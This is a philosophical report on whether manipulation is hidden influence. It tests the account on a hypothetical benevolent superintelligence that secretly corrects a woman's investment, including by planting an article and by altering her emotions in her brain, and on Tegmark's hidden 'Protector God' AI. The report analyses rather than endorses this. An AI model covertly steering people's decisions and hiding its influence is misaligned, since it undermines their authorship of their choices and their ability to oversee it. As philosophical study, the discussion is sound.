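# Manipulation as hidden influence, and whether secret correction by a superintelligence overrides human agency

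## Influence, agency and the question of secret correction

Manipulation is a form of influence that philosophers usually distinguish from both rational persuasion and coercion. A salesman who invents a rival buyer manipulates his customer, and most people would say that a mother who sulks until her son agrees to visit manipulates him too. Philosophers have found it hard to say what the two cases have in common. One influential answer is concealment, meaning that manipulation works because people do not notice it or do not understand it.

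For a long time, philosophers discussed manipulation mainly as part of other topics. Medical ethicists cared about it because a manipulated patient's consent may not be valid. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), one of the earliest sustained discussions is in a 1986 history of informed consent by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King. Much of the recent interest comes from worries about online platforms, the setting in which Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defined manipulation as hidden influence.

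Suppose a future AI system, far more capable than any human, wished people well and secretly corrected their mistakes while leaving every option open. If hidden influence is manipulation, and manipulation takes decisions away from people, then this help would seem to override human agency, however kind it was. Whether it really would depends on what those terms mean.

### Kinds of influence

Influence here means any deliberate change to what a person believes, wants, feels or does. The term is neutral and covers both lectures and bribes.

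Rational persuasion means influencing someone by openly offering reasons they can weigh. For example, a colleague might set out the running costs of two cars and let the buyer check the figures.

Coercion leaves a person only one acceptable option. The standard example is the robber's "your money or your life". In *Coercion*, the philosopher Maximilian Kiener distinguishes physical coercion, which uses force to determine how someone's body moves, from volitional coercion, which usually works through threats and requires the victim to act. A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if they refuse. Robert Nozick, whose 1969 article still shapes the debate, measured "worse off" against a baseline of either what would normally happen or what morally ought to happen. The two usually agree. For example, people are not normally shot for keeping their wallets, and morally they should not be.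 Joel Feinberg thought that some offers also coerce, when they leave a person no choice but to comply or suffer something unacceptable.

In this report, hidden influence is influence that a person is not aware of, or does not understand, and could not easily discover. It differs from deception, which causes a false belief. A seller who swears that a repaired car has never been in an accident deceives the buyer about the car, but she knows he is trying to influence her. Someone can also influence a person secretly using only true statements.

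The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use the term "nudge" for a change in how a choice is presented that predictably shifts behaviour without forbidding any options or changing incentives much. A cafeteria manager who puts fruit at eye level nudges her customers, and so does a surgeon who tells a patient that 90% of patients survive an operation rather than that 10% die.

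Defenders of nudging sometimes reply that something has to go at eye level and the surgeon has to phrase the number one way or the other, so choosing deliberately cannot be manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation answers with an example. Passengers on a packed subway train will inevitably bump into one another, but that does not entitle a man on his way to a job interview to deliberately bump a rival candidate out of the door as it closes. The fact that some influence is unavoidable does not settle whether a chosen influence is legitimate. The same applies to an AI system that people consult all day and that cannot avoid affecting them.

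### Options, agency and autonomy

An option is something a person could do if they chose to. A diner who orders the soup also had the salad as an option, provided the kitchen would have served it, even if she never thought of it. On this definition, an influence can leave an option in place while making the person very unlikely to choose it.

Agency is the capacity to decide and to act on the decision. A commuter who gets tired of waiting for the bus exercises agency by deciding to walk home and then doing so.

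Autonomy means governing one's own life by reasons and values one can endorse as one's own. A student does this when she takes up law because she cares about it, rather than because her father has worn her down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) distinguishes autonomy from freedom, on the grounds that freedom concerns whether a person can act without constraint, while autonomy concerns where the desires that move her came from and whether they are authentically hers.

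Philosophers apply the word "autonomy" both to whole persons and to single matters. An addicted smoker may run her life well in general and still have no control over her smoking. Philosophers also distinguish basic autonomy, which most adults have and which makes them responsible for what they do, from an ideal of complete authenticity that perhaps nobody reaches. One secret intervention is unlikely to destroy a person's basic autonomy, and it cannot take away an ideal she never reached. The concern is whether it takes away her authorship of the particular decision. A person has authorship of a decision when it counts as her own because her own reasons settled it.

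A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system far more capable than any human at almost every intellectual task. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician Irving Good, in a passage that Nautilus reprints, imagined a machine able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man". Some chess programs can already beat every human player, and a superintelligence would have the same advantage in areas such as medicine, investment and understanding people's moods.

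### Two questions about manipulation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry distinguishes the question of which influences count as manipulation (the identification question) from the question of when manipulation is wrong (the evaluation question). Much confusion comes from treating an answer to one as an answer to the other.

If an interrogator plays on a captured terrorist's emotions until she reveals where she has hidden a bomb, he has surely manipulated her, but hardly anyone would say that he should have let the bomb go off. So a person can be sure that something is manipulation and still think it justified.

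The definition of manipulation and the moral judgment of it constrain each other, though. If manipulation is every influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion, and it is always wrong, then dressing up for a job interview is wrong, because one smart outfit gives the employer almost no rational basis for a conclusion about the candidate. A definition that broad needs a milder moral judgment.

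*Online manipulation*, a survey of the field (Jongepier and Klenk 2022), reviews reasons to doubt that "manipulation" implies wrongdoing by definition, as "murder" does. Allen Wood describes a politician who silences a heckler by skilful manipulation when he could have had security drag the man out, and who seems to deserve some credit for it. Wood's stronger argument is that when someone asks what is wrong with social media, "it is manipulative" sounds like an informative answer. If "manipulative" simply meant "wrongly influencing", the answer would only repeat that social media is wrong. Those who think the concept implies wrongdoing can reply that all these cases involve some wrong that other considerations outweigh, but they then have to identify the wrong in each.

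Good intentions make the evaluation question harder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend who manipulates her into keeping to her decision. Most people would not condemn him, but it still seems that it would have been better to help her honestly if he could. Philosophers call such manipulation *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that there is a real moral reason against it, which other considerations can outweigh. The view that manipulation is wrong only because it harms people cannot explain that reason, since the friend has done her nothing but good.

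Even if a benevolent superintelligence overrides agency, showing that it acts wrongly would take a further argument about what agency is worth and what could outweigh it.

### Ordinary manipulation and the reprogrammed mind

In the literature on free will, "manipulation" usually means that a neuroscientist, a demon or a regime of brainwashing installs all or most of a person's beliefs and desires at once. Most people judge that the victim has lost her free will. Some philosophers then argue that a person in a deterministic universe, where earlier events settle everything that happens, is no freer than the victim, and conclude that determinism and free will are incompatible.

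Guilt trips and slanted sales talk differ from wholesale reprogramming because they act on one decision and leave the rest of the person's character in place to resist them or regret giving in. Few writers have asked how the two kinds of manipulation are related, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes. Ordinary manipulation may do on a small scale what reprogramming does on a large one, so that a person who gives in to a guilt trip is slightly less free, but this claim needs an argument.

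The distinction matters here because a superintelligence could combine the two. It might intervene directly in the brain, as in the free will thought experiments, for a purpose as modest as dissuading someone from a bad purchase. Horror at the method would then be a poor guide to how much agency the person had lost. Ten thousand small corrections over a lifetime might also add up to something closer to reprogramming than any one of them would suggest.

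### The savings example

A woman is about to put her savings into a business. She is excited about it. The business is failing, and she does not know this. A benevolent superintelligence does know, and it can help her in any of three ways without her ever finding out:

(a) It can rescue the business, say by steering a large customer towards it, so that her investment turns out well.

(b) It can arrange for a true and relevant article about the business to reach her.

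(c) It can dampen her enthusiasm directly in her brain.

In all three cases, she remains free to invest, and if she decides to transfer the money, the transfer goes through. Each is a *secret correction*, an undisclosed intervention that removes no options and is meant to improve a person's decision or its result. None of them looks like coercion either. The superintelligence makes no threats or demands, and even (c), which acts on her physically, does not determine how her body moves.

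The three differ in where they act. Rescuing the business changes the world around her, and dampening her enthusiasm changes her. Philosophers draw a similar distinction between manipulating situations and manipulating persons. In Joel Rudinow's example, a malingerer who wants to get into a psychiatric ward fakes a suicide attempt in front of a police officer. The officer believes him and asks the hospital to admit him. The psychiatrist sees through the act, but her hospital's rules oblige her to admit him anyway. The malingerer gave the officer a false belief but only limited the psychiatrist's options. Claudia Mills would reserve the word "manipulation" for some of the cases that change something internal to the person.

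The article in (b) shows how hard this line is to draw. In *Othello*, Iago leaves a handkerchief where Othello will draw the wrong conclusion from it. Iago changes only the surroundings, yet his target is plainly Othello's mind. The superintelligence does the same when it places an article where the woman will read it, except that the article is true and her conclusion is correct.

The idea of a hidden, benevolent superintelligence appears in Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, whose twelve futures Ariel Conn (2017) summarises in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*. In the "Protector God" scenario, an almost all-powerful AI maximises human happiness. It intervenes only in ways that preserve people's feeling of control over their own destiny, and it hides so well that many doubt it exists. In the "Benevolent Dictator" scenario, by contrast, everybody knows that the AI runs society and enforces strict rules,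 and most people approve. Whether people under a Protector God are actually in control is disputed, because a person can feel in control without being so.

The example also assumes that the superintelligence acts on purpose. Many philosophers hold that manipulation requires an intention, and Jongepier and Klenk point out that if so, a technology that cannot have intentions can only be the instrument of a human manipulator. Others require less, including Klenk himself, who counts an influence as manipulative when the influencer does not care whether its method reveals reasons to the person. The example avoids this dispute by stipulating that the superintelligence means to help, but it might arise again with an actual system.

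### The argument

The worry about secret correction can now be set out in three premises.

1. Influence on a decision that works only because it is hidden is manipulation.
2. Manipulation takes the decision out of a person's hands even when it removes no option.
3. A superintelligence's secret corrections are influences of that kind: they work on a decision, and only because they are hidden.

So a superintelligence's secret corrections override human agency.

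Premise 1 makes concealment sufficient for manipulation but not necessary, so it allows that plenty of manipulation may be open. A teenager who nags his parents for a new phone, for example, hides neither what he wants nor how he means to get it. If nagging is manipulation, then not all manipulation is hidden, but this does not affect the argument about superintelligence. A counterexample to premise 1 would be an influence that works only because nobody notices it and yet is not manipulation.

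Alan Strudler defends almost exactly the claim required. He offers "a sufficient even though not exhaustive characterization of manipulation": someone changes a person's behaviour through a chain of events that has its effect only because the person is unaware of it. The word "only" matters because an influence can be secret without depending on secrecy. For example, a friend might pay for an anonymous reminder about a dental appointment, which premise 1 does not cover because the patient would have been just as glad to get it from the friend openly.

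A broader objection comes from Felicia Ackerman's view that deceptiveness, pressure, shrewdness and several other features all bear on whether an influence is manipulative, but that none of them guarantees it. If she is right, premise 1 fails as a strict rule. A weaker version, on which such influences are usually manipulative, could still be true, but then the conclusion would also hold only usually, and someone would have to check whether the superintelligence is an exception.

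Joseph Raz's view supports premise 2. He held that manipulation leaves a person's options alone but perverts the way she reaches decisions. Sarah Buss, however, doubts that the manipulated person has lost her choice. Premise 2 may also be true only by definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on autonomy describes an autonomous life as one led by motives that are not "the product of manipulative or distorting external forces". If autonomy partly means freedom from manipulation, then the claim that manipulation reduces autonomy is only about what the words mean. To make the premise substantive, its defender must describe what the woman with the savings has lost without using the word "manipulation", and that loss must be one of agency, since the conclusion is about agency.

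Premise 3 has to hold separately for the rescue, the article and the dampened enthusiasm. The rescue is the difficult case because it leaves the woman's decision unchanged and affects only its outcome. A defender of the argument must therefore first explain how the rescue influences a decision at all.

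## The account of manipulation as hidden influence

Premise 1 needs an explanation of why concealment should matter so much, since people fail to notice most of what affects their decisions, from the weather to the lighting in a shop, and rarely feel wronged by it. *Online Manipulation: Hidden Influences in a Digital World* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) offers one. The paper is intended for lawyers and regulators, but most of its argument applies equally well to manipulation without computers. Alan Ware and Robert Goodin had tied manipulation to concealment decades earlier. Susser and colleagues add an account of what concealment does to the person deciding.

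### Who makes the decision

Susser and colleagues' running example is a car dealership manager who wants her sales team to work longer hours. She can argue that shoppers stay out later in summer, so late shifts would bring in more commission. If that fails, she can offer overtime pay. The argument changes how the team understand their options, while the pay changes the options themselves, but Susser and colleagues count both as persuasion. The manager acts openly, and anyone who thinks the money is not worth it can decline the extra hours.

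She can also threaten to fire people who leave on time. For an employee with no other job prospects, this is coercion. Coercion works only on someone who can still think, because an employee who did not understand the threat would have no motive to obey it. A coerced person sees one tolerable course, takes it, and can explain exactly why afterwards. A few people even refuse, as some German gentiles did when the Nazis threatened them with death for not giving up their Jewish neighbours. So under both persuasion and coercion, the person still makes the decision, even if coercion leaves very little to decide.

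On this view, a manipulator interferes with how someone makes up her mind, and so displaces her as the decider. Susser and colleagues describe this as a loss of authorship. Following Joseph Raz, they add that a person is at most part-author of her own life, since other people and circumstances shape every choice. Being a part-author means treating one's own reasons as the ones that settle the matter. Manipulation usually takes away only some of this authorship.

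Manipulation displaces someone as the decider without using force, and Susser and colleagues conclude that it has to be hidden to do this. Suppose a manager keeps mentioning an employee's mortgage to make him anxious about money. Once he sees what she is doing, he can take it into account. He might discount the anxiety, resent her for it, or decide that she has a point and stay late. Her tactic can bypass his judgment only while he is unaware of it or misunderstands it.

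This account defines manipulation by the target's lack of awareness, not by a failure of rationality. Allen Wood holds that manipulation circumvents or subverts rational decision-making. Susser and colleagues disagree, because an open influence can move someone irrationally without manipulating her, and a manipulated person can still reason well. Their shorter companion paper, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019), describes someone who gets his partner to clean the house by lying that her mother is coming to visit. Given what she believes, cleaning the house is sensible.

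### The martini cases

The main rival that Susser and colleagues consider is Robert Noggle's theory that manipulation means moving someone's "psychological levers" (their beliefs, desires or emotions) away from certain ideals. Beliefs should be true, desires should aim at what the person has reason to want, and emotions should suit the situation. Susser and colleagues argue against this theory with a pair of cases.

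In one example, a man loves martinis but should not drink. His friends know this, but they do not want to feel like the only drunks in the room, so they parade the finest martinis in front of him until he has one. They have made him want something he has good reason to avoid, which looks like manipulation on Noggle's theory. Susser and colleagues say it is not. If the man cannot resist, his friends have coerced him. If he can resist and does not, he has let a bad reason persuade him. If he struggles with the temptation and loses, the struggle and the choice were still his own, just as they would have been if he had noticed a perfect martini on the next table.

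In the other case, the man worries about his weight and plans to spend the evening drinking, although he agrees he should not. A different set of friends hear of the plan and share articles on Facebook and Twitter about the calories in alcohol and the link between drinking and weight gain, knowing he will probably see them. He reads the articles and decides not to drink, unaware that his friends had plotted to influence him. Susser and colleagues hold that these friends have manipulated him, even though they moved him towards a decision he himself considers better. Since manipulation can improve a decision, it cannot consist in making decisions worse. On their view, the scheming friends differ from the tempting ones because the man did not know about the scheme.

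Correction (b) in the savings example, the article about the failing business, is almost the same as the case of the martini lover. The information is accurate and bears on something the woman cares about, she is free to ignore it, and she does not know that anyone put it in front of her. Anyone who accepts that the friends manipulate the man with the articles about calories must also accept that the superintelligence manipulates the woman. If anything, the superintelligence goes further than the friends, since the man already thought his plan was bad and the woman has no doubts about hers.

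But the verdict on the articles is hard to reconcile with the explanation for it. According to Susser and colleagues, the man would feel manipulated if he found out why the articles had appeared in his feed, because he would realise that someone else's reasons had motivated him. But the reason he acted on was that alcohol is fattening, which is true and which he cares about. He just did not know why he was being shown the articles. Elsewhere in the paper, Susser and colleagues set a modest standard for acting autonomously. A person must be able to say roughly, if asked, what reasons moved him, and he must be able to endorse those reasons. The martini lover can say that he read about the calories and changed his mind, so he seems to have acted autonomously by that standard.

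They could reply that he was assuming nobody had chosen the articles in his feed to change his mind. This complaint is serious if the selection misleads him, for instance if his friends leave out good evidence that the occasional drink would do his weight no harm. It is much weaker if the articles give a fair picture. He may still be annoyed that his friends went behind his back, but people can resent a breach of trust without having lost control of a decision.

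In the companion paper, Susser and colleagues give a better example of how hidden kindness might harm someone. A well-meaning manipulator subtly gets a man to eat better, exercise and work hard. The man ends up healthier and perhaps richer, but "opaque to himself". They compare him to a person who has fought a bad habit all his life and one day finds it gone. That person would be glad, but he might also be confused and suspicious about where the change came from. Susser and colleagues regard this opacity as a harm even when the manipulator is only helping someone towards goals he chose himself. They do not say that inflicting it is always wrong, because saving someone's life, for example, could outweigh it.

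The vanished habit resembles correction (c) much more than (b). If a woman's enthusiasm for an investment disappears overnight because something has altered her brain, she cannot explain the change to herself, as she could if she had read that the business was losing money.

### The definition and what it covers

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as "imposing a hidden or covert influence on another person's decision-making". The influence may act on beliefs, desires, emotions, habits or behaviour. It is hidden if the person is not conscious of it, or if it keeps her from becoming conscious of it by undermining assumptions that are usually reliable. The second condition matters because people often know that someone is influencing them but are wrong about how. If the dealership manager holds a convincing fake gun to her team's heads, they know she wants them to stay late but have a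 false belief about what will happen if they refuse. Nearly all deception therefore counts as manipulation, but some manipulation is not deception, because a manipulator can also use true statements or play on a feeling without changing any beliefs.

Two other features usually accompany concealment. Manipulators exploit vulnerabilities, either general biases, such as the tendency to give too much weight to what comes easily to mind, or private sore points, such as a partner's lingering guilt. They also target particular people. Strictly, though, "the only necessary condition of manipulation is that the influence is hidden". Exploiting a vulnerability is how someone imposes a hidden influence, and targeting makes the manipulation worse because a strategy tends to work better the more closely it fits the person's weaknesses. Susser (2019), in *Invisible Influence*, illustrates targeting with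 the cafeteria that Thaler and Sunstein use to explain nudges. He asks what would happen if the cafeteria arranged the food differently for each person who walked in. Websites and apps routinely make this kind of adjustment, though it would be difficult in a real cafeteria.

The companion paper uses a tighter definition, on which manipulating someone means influencing her intentionally and covertly *by* targeting and exploiting her vulnerabilities. The difference hardly matters in harmful cases, but it can decide whether benevolent influence counts as manipulation. Susser and colleagues treat a lack of information as a vulnerability, which liars exploit, but someone who shares a true and relevant article is providing the missing information. Correction (b) is therefore probably not manipulation on the tighter definition, and the friends who share articles about calories may not be manipulators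 either. The companion paper refers readers to the longer article for a fuller defence of the account, so the broader definition should probably take precedence. But the longer article's discussion of nudges raises the same uncertainty. Susser and colleagues count a nudge as manipulative there if it is hidden and also exploits a vulnerability, and they don't count nutrition labels as manipulative, partly because the labels help people deliberate.

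The broad definition also goes further than premise 1, which covers only influences that work *because* they are hidden. The martini lover's friends could perhaps have handed him the articles and said, "You should read these before tonight", with the same result. If so, premise 1 would not cover the secret version, though Susser and colleagues would still call it manipulation. So someone could accept premise 1 and reject their definition.

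Dampening the woman's enthusiasm easily fits the definition, since it influences her emotions without her knowledge. The remaining correction, the rescue, does not fit because it does not affect her decision-making.

### Why there has to be a manipulator

Susser and colleagues say that hiddenness is the only necessary condition, but they also require intention, because by "hidden influence" they mean influence that someone intends to be hidden. A shopper who buys more because the sun is out has therefore not been manipulated. People expect that some causes of their behaviour lie outside their awareness, and this does not make them feel that their actions are any less their own. But they do not expect somebody to be deliberately meddling. They assume, and Susser and colleagues think they are entitled to assume, that they do not live with Descartes' evil demon, an imagined being who feeds a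 person nothing but illusions, or on the set of *The Truman Show*, a film about a man whose whole town is secretly a television studio.

This seems right as a description of how people use the word "manipulation", but it creates a difficulty for the explanation. The shopper is as unaware of the sunshine as he would be of a hidden lamp that the shopkeeper had installed to put him in a buying mood. If people lose their authorship because they are unaware of an influence, he loses as much in both cases. If he loses it only with the lamp, then the loss comes from being subject to someone else's plan, and concealment matters because it keeps him from knowing about the plan. Susser and colleagues draw on both unawareness and subjection to another person's will, and do not say how much each contributes to the loss of authorship.

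### Success, failure and manipulative practices

On Susser and colleagues' account, an attempt to manipulate someone becomes manipulation only if it stays hidden and affects how the target decides. Deception also has to succeed, since the target must come to believe something false, whereas lying only requires asserting it.

Susser and colleagues argue that manipulation does not have to change what the target decides, because the harm lies in the process of deciding. Goodin, by contrast, thought that a manipulator must get people to act against their will, and a critic might add that nobody has manipulated a voter who would have voted the same way anyway. Susser and colleagues quote T. M. Scanlon, who wants to choose his own furniture and write his own lectures even though a decorator or a talented graduate student might do it better. People value making up their own minds, and would feel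 estranged from a choice if they learned that someone had secretly been driving them towards it, even if they would have made it anyway.

Scanlon's example shows that choosing for oneself has a value apart from the result. It is less clear that the example also shows that manipulation removes this value. Scanlon has not chosen the sofa if the decorator picks it, but he has done some of the choosing if the decorator secretly leaves a magazine open at a picture of the sofa and Scanlon sees it, likes it and buys it. It would take a further argument to show that this choice no longer expresses his taste.

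If influence counts as manipulation only when it succeeds, actual cases are difficult to prove, because an investigator would have to establish both what the influencer intended and what went on in the target's mind. Susser and colleagues therefore turn from manipulation to *manipulative practices*, strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. An investigator can identify one without showing that it worked, by asking whether the influencer was trying to conceal the influence, whether it was meant to exploit a vulnerability and how closely it was targeted.

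The distinction also helps with an objection from Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation: sometimes hidden, always careless*. Klenk describes a car salesman who appeals to a buyer's pride by telling him to imagine what his colleagues would think. If the buyer sees through this, the success condition implies that no manipulation took place. Klenk finds that implausible, because whether an act is manipulation should depend on what the manipulator does, not on whether the victim notices. He also thinks the condition suggests that victims have a duty to be more alert, and that it will tempt governments to educate the public when they should be restraining the manipulators.

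These consequences do not follow if manipulative practices are blameworthy in themselves. A gunman who misses because his target ducks has still attempted murder, and nobody infers that people have a duty to duck or that the police should ignore failed gunmen. Likewise, the salesman engaged in a manipulative practice whether or not the buyer noticed. Klenk considers a similar reply, which separates manipulative behaviour from its effect on the target, and objects that defenders of the hidden-influence account meant to describe the behaviour. But the category of manipulative practices does describe the behaviour.

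### Facebook, Cambridge Analytica and Uber

Susser and colleagues apply the account to three companies, using the facts available in 2019. In May 2017 an Australian newspaper reported, from a leaked Facebook strategy document, that Facebook could tell from teenagers' posts, pictures and activity when they felt anxious, useless or a failure, and that advertisers could use the platform to reach users as young as fourteen at those moments. Susser and colleagues call this practice "manipulative beyond any doubt". It targets individuals and exploits vulnerabilities by design, and few of the teenagers would know why they were seeing that advertisement just then. The only doubt is whether it happened, since Facebook said that the report was misleading and denied using the information to target advertisements.

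Cambridge Analytica was a political consultancy that worked on the 2016 American presidential election. A few hundred thousand people took a personality quiz through a Facebook app. The app also collected data from their friends' accounts, possibly reaching 87 million accounts in all. The company claimed to have built profiles of about 220 million American voters and to fit its messages to their personalities. A whistleblower, Christopher Wylie, said it had set out to target people's "inner demons". Susser and colleagues consider this practice manipulative too, because voters were unlikely to know that anyone had tailored the advertisements to them, or how.

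They are less consistent about whether it worked. In one passage they treat some effect as beyond dispute, though they doubt that it decided the election. In another they call the extent of the effect a mystery. Without good evidence that the advertisements affected people's decisions, their definitions support calling the practice manipulative, but not saying that it manipulated anyone.

Uber, the ride-hailing company, is the most useful of the three cases because the verdicts differ. Uber treats its drivers as independent contractors, so it cannot order them to work. It does best when many drivers are on the road, whereas drivers do best when few are and fares rise. Uber therefore tries to influence when and where they drive.

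Susser and colleagues count Uber's "heat maps" of passenger demand as clearly manipulative, because the maps mix current demand with predicted demand in a way that misleads drivers. Susser, drawing on work by Ryan Calo and Alex Rosenblat, writes that drivers used to see coloured zones with the exact fare premium in each. In October 2015 Uber removed the premiums and kept the colours, so drivers who had learned to head for the red zones could keep doing so with no guarantee of what they would earn there.

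The app also offers a driver the next passenger before he has finished with the current one. This exploits people's need for time to decide whether to carry on working, but it does so openly. Susser and colleagues think drivers probably feel pressured rather than tricked, and conclude that the feature is not obviously manipulative, though it may be objectionable on other grounds. They reach a similar conclusion about the messages that appear when a driver tries to log off, such as one telling him he is ten dollars away from making $330. The amount is arbitrary and the message plays on people's preoccupation with goals, but it is neither hidden nor closely targeted. Susser and colleagues would worry about manipulation if Uber secretly matched the amounts to the dates when a driver's bills came due.

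The verdict on these messages is hard to reconcile with the companion paper, where Susser and colleagues call it "plausibly manipulative" to put healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria. A customer can see the fruit as plainly as a driver can see the message, and neither is likely to be thinking about the bias involved. Perhaps the difference is that the driver knows Uber wants him on the road, while the customer may not suspect that anyone arranged the shelves for a purpose. In that case, manipulation requires a hidden purpose. But the reason they give for suspecting manipulation in the cafeteria is that the placement works outside the customer's awareness, which concerns a hidden mechanism rather than a hidden purpose.

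### Whether noticing restores authorship

The claim that manipulation must be hidden rests on the idea that a person who notices an influence regains control of her decision. She has to notice it in time, since learning about it a week later only explains the decision she made. She also has to understand enough about it. Susser and colleagues concede in the companion paper that merely telling people they are being manipulated does not neutralise the effects. For that, people would need to understand who is manipulating them, with what strategies, and why.

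Two of Klenk's cases suggest that even this may not be enough. Zaire is an expert in online advertising. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products, and she knows exactly how and why they reach her. She had no plans to have children and tries to ignore the advertisements, but she begins to doubt her decision. Marianne is a moderate Republican who uses Twitter a lot. She knows that the radicals she follows are trying to provoke her, and she believes that the algorithm promotes whatever stirs people up. She still becomes more resentful of the media and the Left.

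Defenders of the account can say that Zaire has lost nothing. An influence can move a person without taking away her authorship, as when a good film makes her rethink how she lives. Klenk's description leaves open the possibility that the advertisements merely prompted Zaire to reconsider and that the doubts are her own.

Marianne is more of a problem. She does not endorse her resentment, but she cannot help feeling it. If it affects how she votes, she is acting partly on a feeling that she knows other people produced on purpose. Susser and colleagues hold that autonomous people can endorse their motives as their own, but Marianne cannot endorse this one, even though nobody has hidden anything from her.

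Their answer to the tempted martini lover would apply here as well: either Marianne can resist the influence, in which case she has acted on a bad reason, or she cannot, in which case it is coercion. But they define coercion as leaving a person only one acceptable option, and Marianne can vote for anyone she likes. A martini lover who cannot resist also has another acceptable option, a glass of water, which he himself considers better but cannot bring himself to choose. So there seem to be open influences that neither remove options nor offer reasons for the person to weigh, and the account has no category for them.

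Correction (c) is a clearer example if the superintelligence announces it. Suppose it tells the woman that it will dampen her enthusiasm, explains how and why, and then does so. None of the influence is hidden from her, but she cannot weigh it as she would weigh an argument, because it has changed the feelings she uses to weigh things. At best she can try to compensate, perhaps by reminding herself that her indifference is artificial and investing anyway. How well people can do this is a question for experiments.

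These cases weaken the best reason for believing premise 1, though they don't refute it, since it allows for open manipulation. Susser and colleagues argue that people lose authorship because they are unaware of the influence. But if Marianne can lose some authorship while aware of the influence, and the man who reads his friends' articles can keep his without knowing of their plot, then awareness cannot be the whole explanation. It may matter just as much whether the influence gives the person a reason she can assess, as the articles do and the dampening does not.

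## What has to be hidden for an influence to count

People can know about one part of an influence and be ignorant of another. A man may know that a shop wants his money but not how it gets him to spend it. A woman may have read that her government nudges people and still not recognise the nudge in her pension forms. A definition of manipulation as hidden influence therefore has to specify what is hidden, and writers who agree that manipulators conceal something disagree about what they conceal.

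### Five things that can be hidden

Suppose a supermarket pipes the smell of fresh bread to its entrance, and a shopper who came for milk also buys a loaf. If he never notices the smell, the *existence* of the influence is hidden from him. If he notices it but thinks it comes from the bakery next door, its *source* is hidden. If he knows the supermarket makes the smell but thinks it is meant to mask a problem with the drains, its *aim* is hidden. If he knows the smell is meant to sell bread but doesn't understand how a smell does that, its *mechanism* is hidden. If he knows all of this but still believes he would have bought the loaf anyway, only its *effect* on him is hidden.

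Whoever hides the existence of an influence usually hides the other four things with it. The woman with the savings has no idea that a superintelligence is taking an interest in her, so all five are hidden from her. Even so, secret correction may not satisfy every version of the hidden-influence account, because some definitions also require the manipulator to give a false impression or to work against the person's will, and a benevolent superintelligence may do neither. The distinctions between the five things also matter for what the superintelligence would have to reveal to stop being secret. For instance, it could announce to everyone that it sometimes corrects people's decisions but never tell anyone when.

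All five concern the influence itself, but a person can also lack facts about the choice in front of her. Sunstein (2015), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, imagines officials who warn people that their risk of dying from heart disease will triple unless they change some habit, when the risk would go from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000. The officials are open about their aim but leave out the baseline. Sunstein counts that as manipulation, at least of a mild kind, though he thinks it might be justified if it saved enough lives. The article about the failing business is the reverse case, because the superintelligence hides everything about itself without hiding any facts about the business.

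### Hiding the influence

One condition in Alan Ware's 1981 definition of manipulation, as Susser and colleagues quote it, is that the person manipulated "either has no knowledge of, or does not understand" the ways in which the manipulator affects his choices. This condition is wide because it can be met when either the influence itself or the way it works is hidden. Cohen (2023), in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, describes a drug company that makes its tranquillisers blue because people associate blue with calm. Customers come to think the pills are stronger than a rival's orange ones. They can see the colour and know the company wants to sell pills, but they meet Ware's condition because they do not understand how the colour affects their judgment. Cohen agrees that the company has manipulated them but denies that it has deceived them, because a colour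 does not assert anything and so cannot be false.

Susser and colleagues say that Ware explained the importance of awareness by the opportunity to consent, whereas they explain it by people's authorship of their decisions. If the woman with the savings finds out about the article, she might complain that nobody gave her the chance to turn down the help, or that the decision was not really hers. She could be right about the first and wrong about the second, but Premise 2 depends on the second.

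Robert Goodin's *Manipulatory Politics* (1980) adds a condition about the person's will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation quotes his two questions for identifying it, which are whether the interference is deceptive and whether it is contrary to the "putative will" of the people affected, meaning roughly what one would presume them to want. It is unclear how much concealment he requires. Susser and colleagues take "deceptive" to mean much the same as "hidden", while the Encyclopedia entry groups Goodin with those who view manipulation as trickery.

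The question about the will is the harder one for benevolent influence. The woman wants to put her savings into this business so that they will grow. The article thwarts this plan but serves its purpose. If her putative will is the plan, Goodin's test might count the article as manipulation. If it is the purpose, neither the article nor dampening her enthusiasm can be manipulation, however well the superintelligence hides its influence. It would be strange if secretly altering someone's brain didn't count as manipulation merely because it made her richer, so a defender of Goodin should probably treat the plan as her putative will.

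Premise 1 follows Alan Strudler's 2005 definition, on which the influence has its effect only because the person is unaware of it. As with Ware, either the influence's existence or its mechanism might be hidden. But Strudler, unlike Ware, requires the concealment to make a difference. If customers would buy the blue pills just as often after learning about the associations of blue, the company meets Ware's condition but not Strudler's.

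### Hiding the aim

A guilt trip is easy to notice. Examples like this have led some philosophers to say that a manipulator need only hide the purpose of her influence, not the influence itself. The Encyclopedia entry suggests why this might be enough. Someone who knows that a friend is trying to influence him, but is wrong about her motives, may not think to ask whether he should resist. Othello knows that Iago is telling him things about his wife, but he listens because he doesn't know that Iago wants to destroy him.

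Radim Bělohrad defended a view of this kind in 2019. He holds that the manipulator "always projects intentions that differ from her real intentions". On this view, she has to give the impression of having different aims, not merely stay silent about her real ones. As Cohen sets it out, Bělohrad's argument is that all manipulation is deception because it always involves a lack of transparency about the manipulator's intentions, which gives the target false beliefs about the manipulator's state of mind.

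Cohen rejects both steps. He argues that hidden intentions do not always deceive, using a distinction between ignorance and error from the literature on lying. Someone who prevents another person from acquiring a true belief keeps her ignorant, which is different from leading her into error. A customer buying a rope does not usually tell the shopkeeper why he wants it, and nobody would say he has deceived the shopkeeper.

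In secret correction, nobody knows about the superintelligence, so it does not project any intentions, and the woman has no beliefs about its motives, true or false. Taken literally, Bělohrad's definition therefore counts only manipulators who show themselves and pretend, and excludes those who hide completely. He could reply that an article planted to look like ordinary news gives the false impression that nobody intended anything by it. This is plausible for the article, but harder to extend to the dampened enthusiasm, because the woman is not shown anything and just feels less keen.

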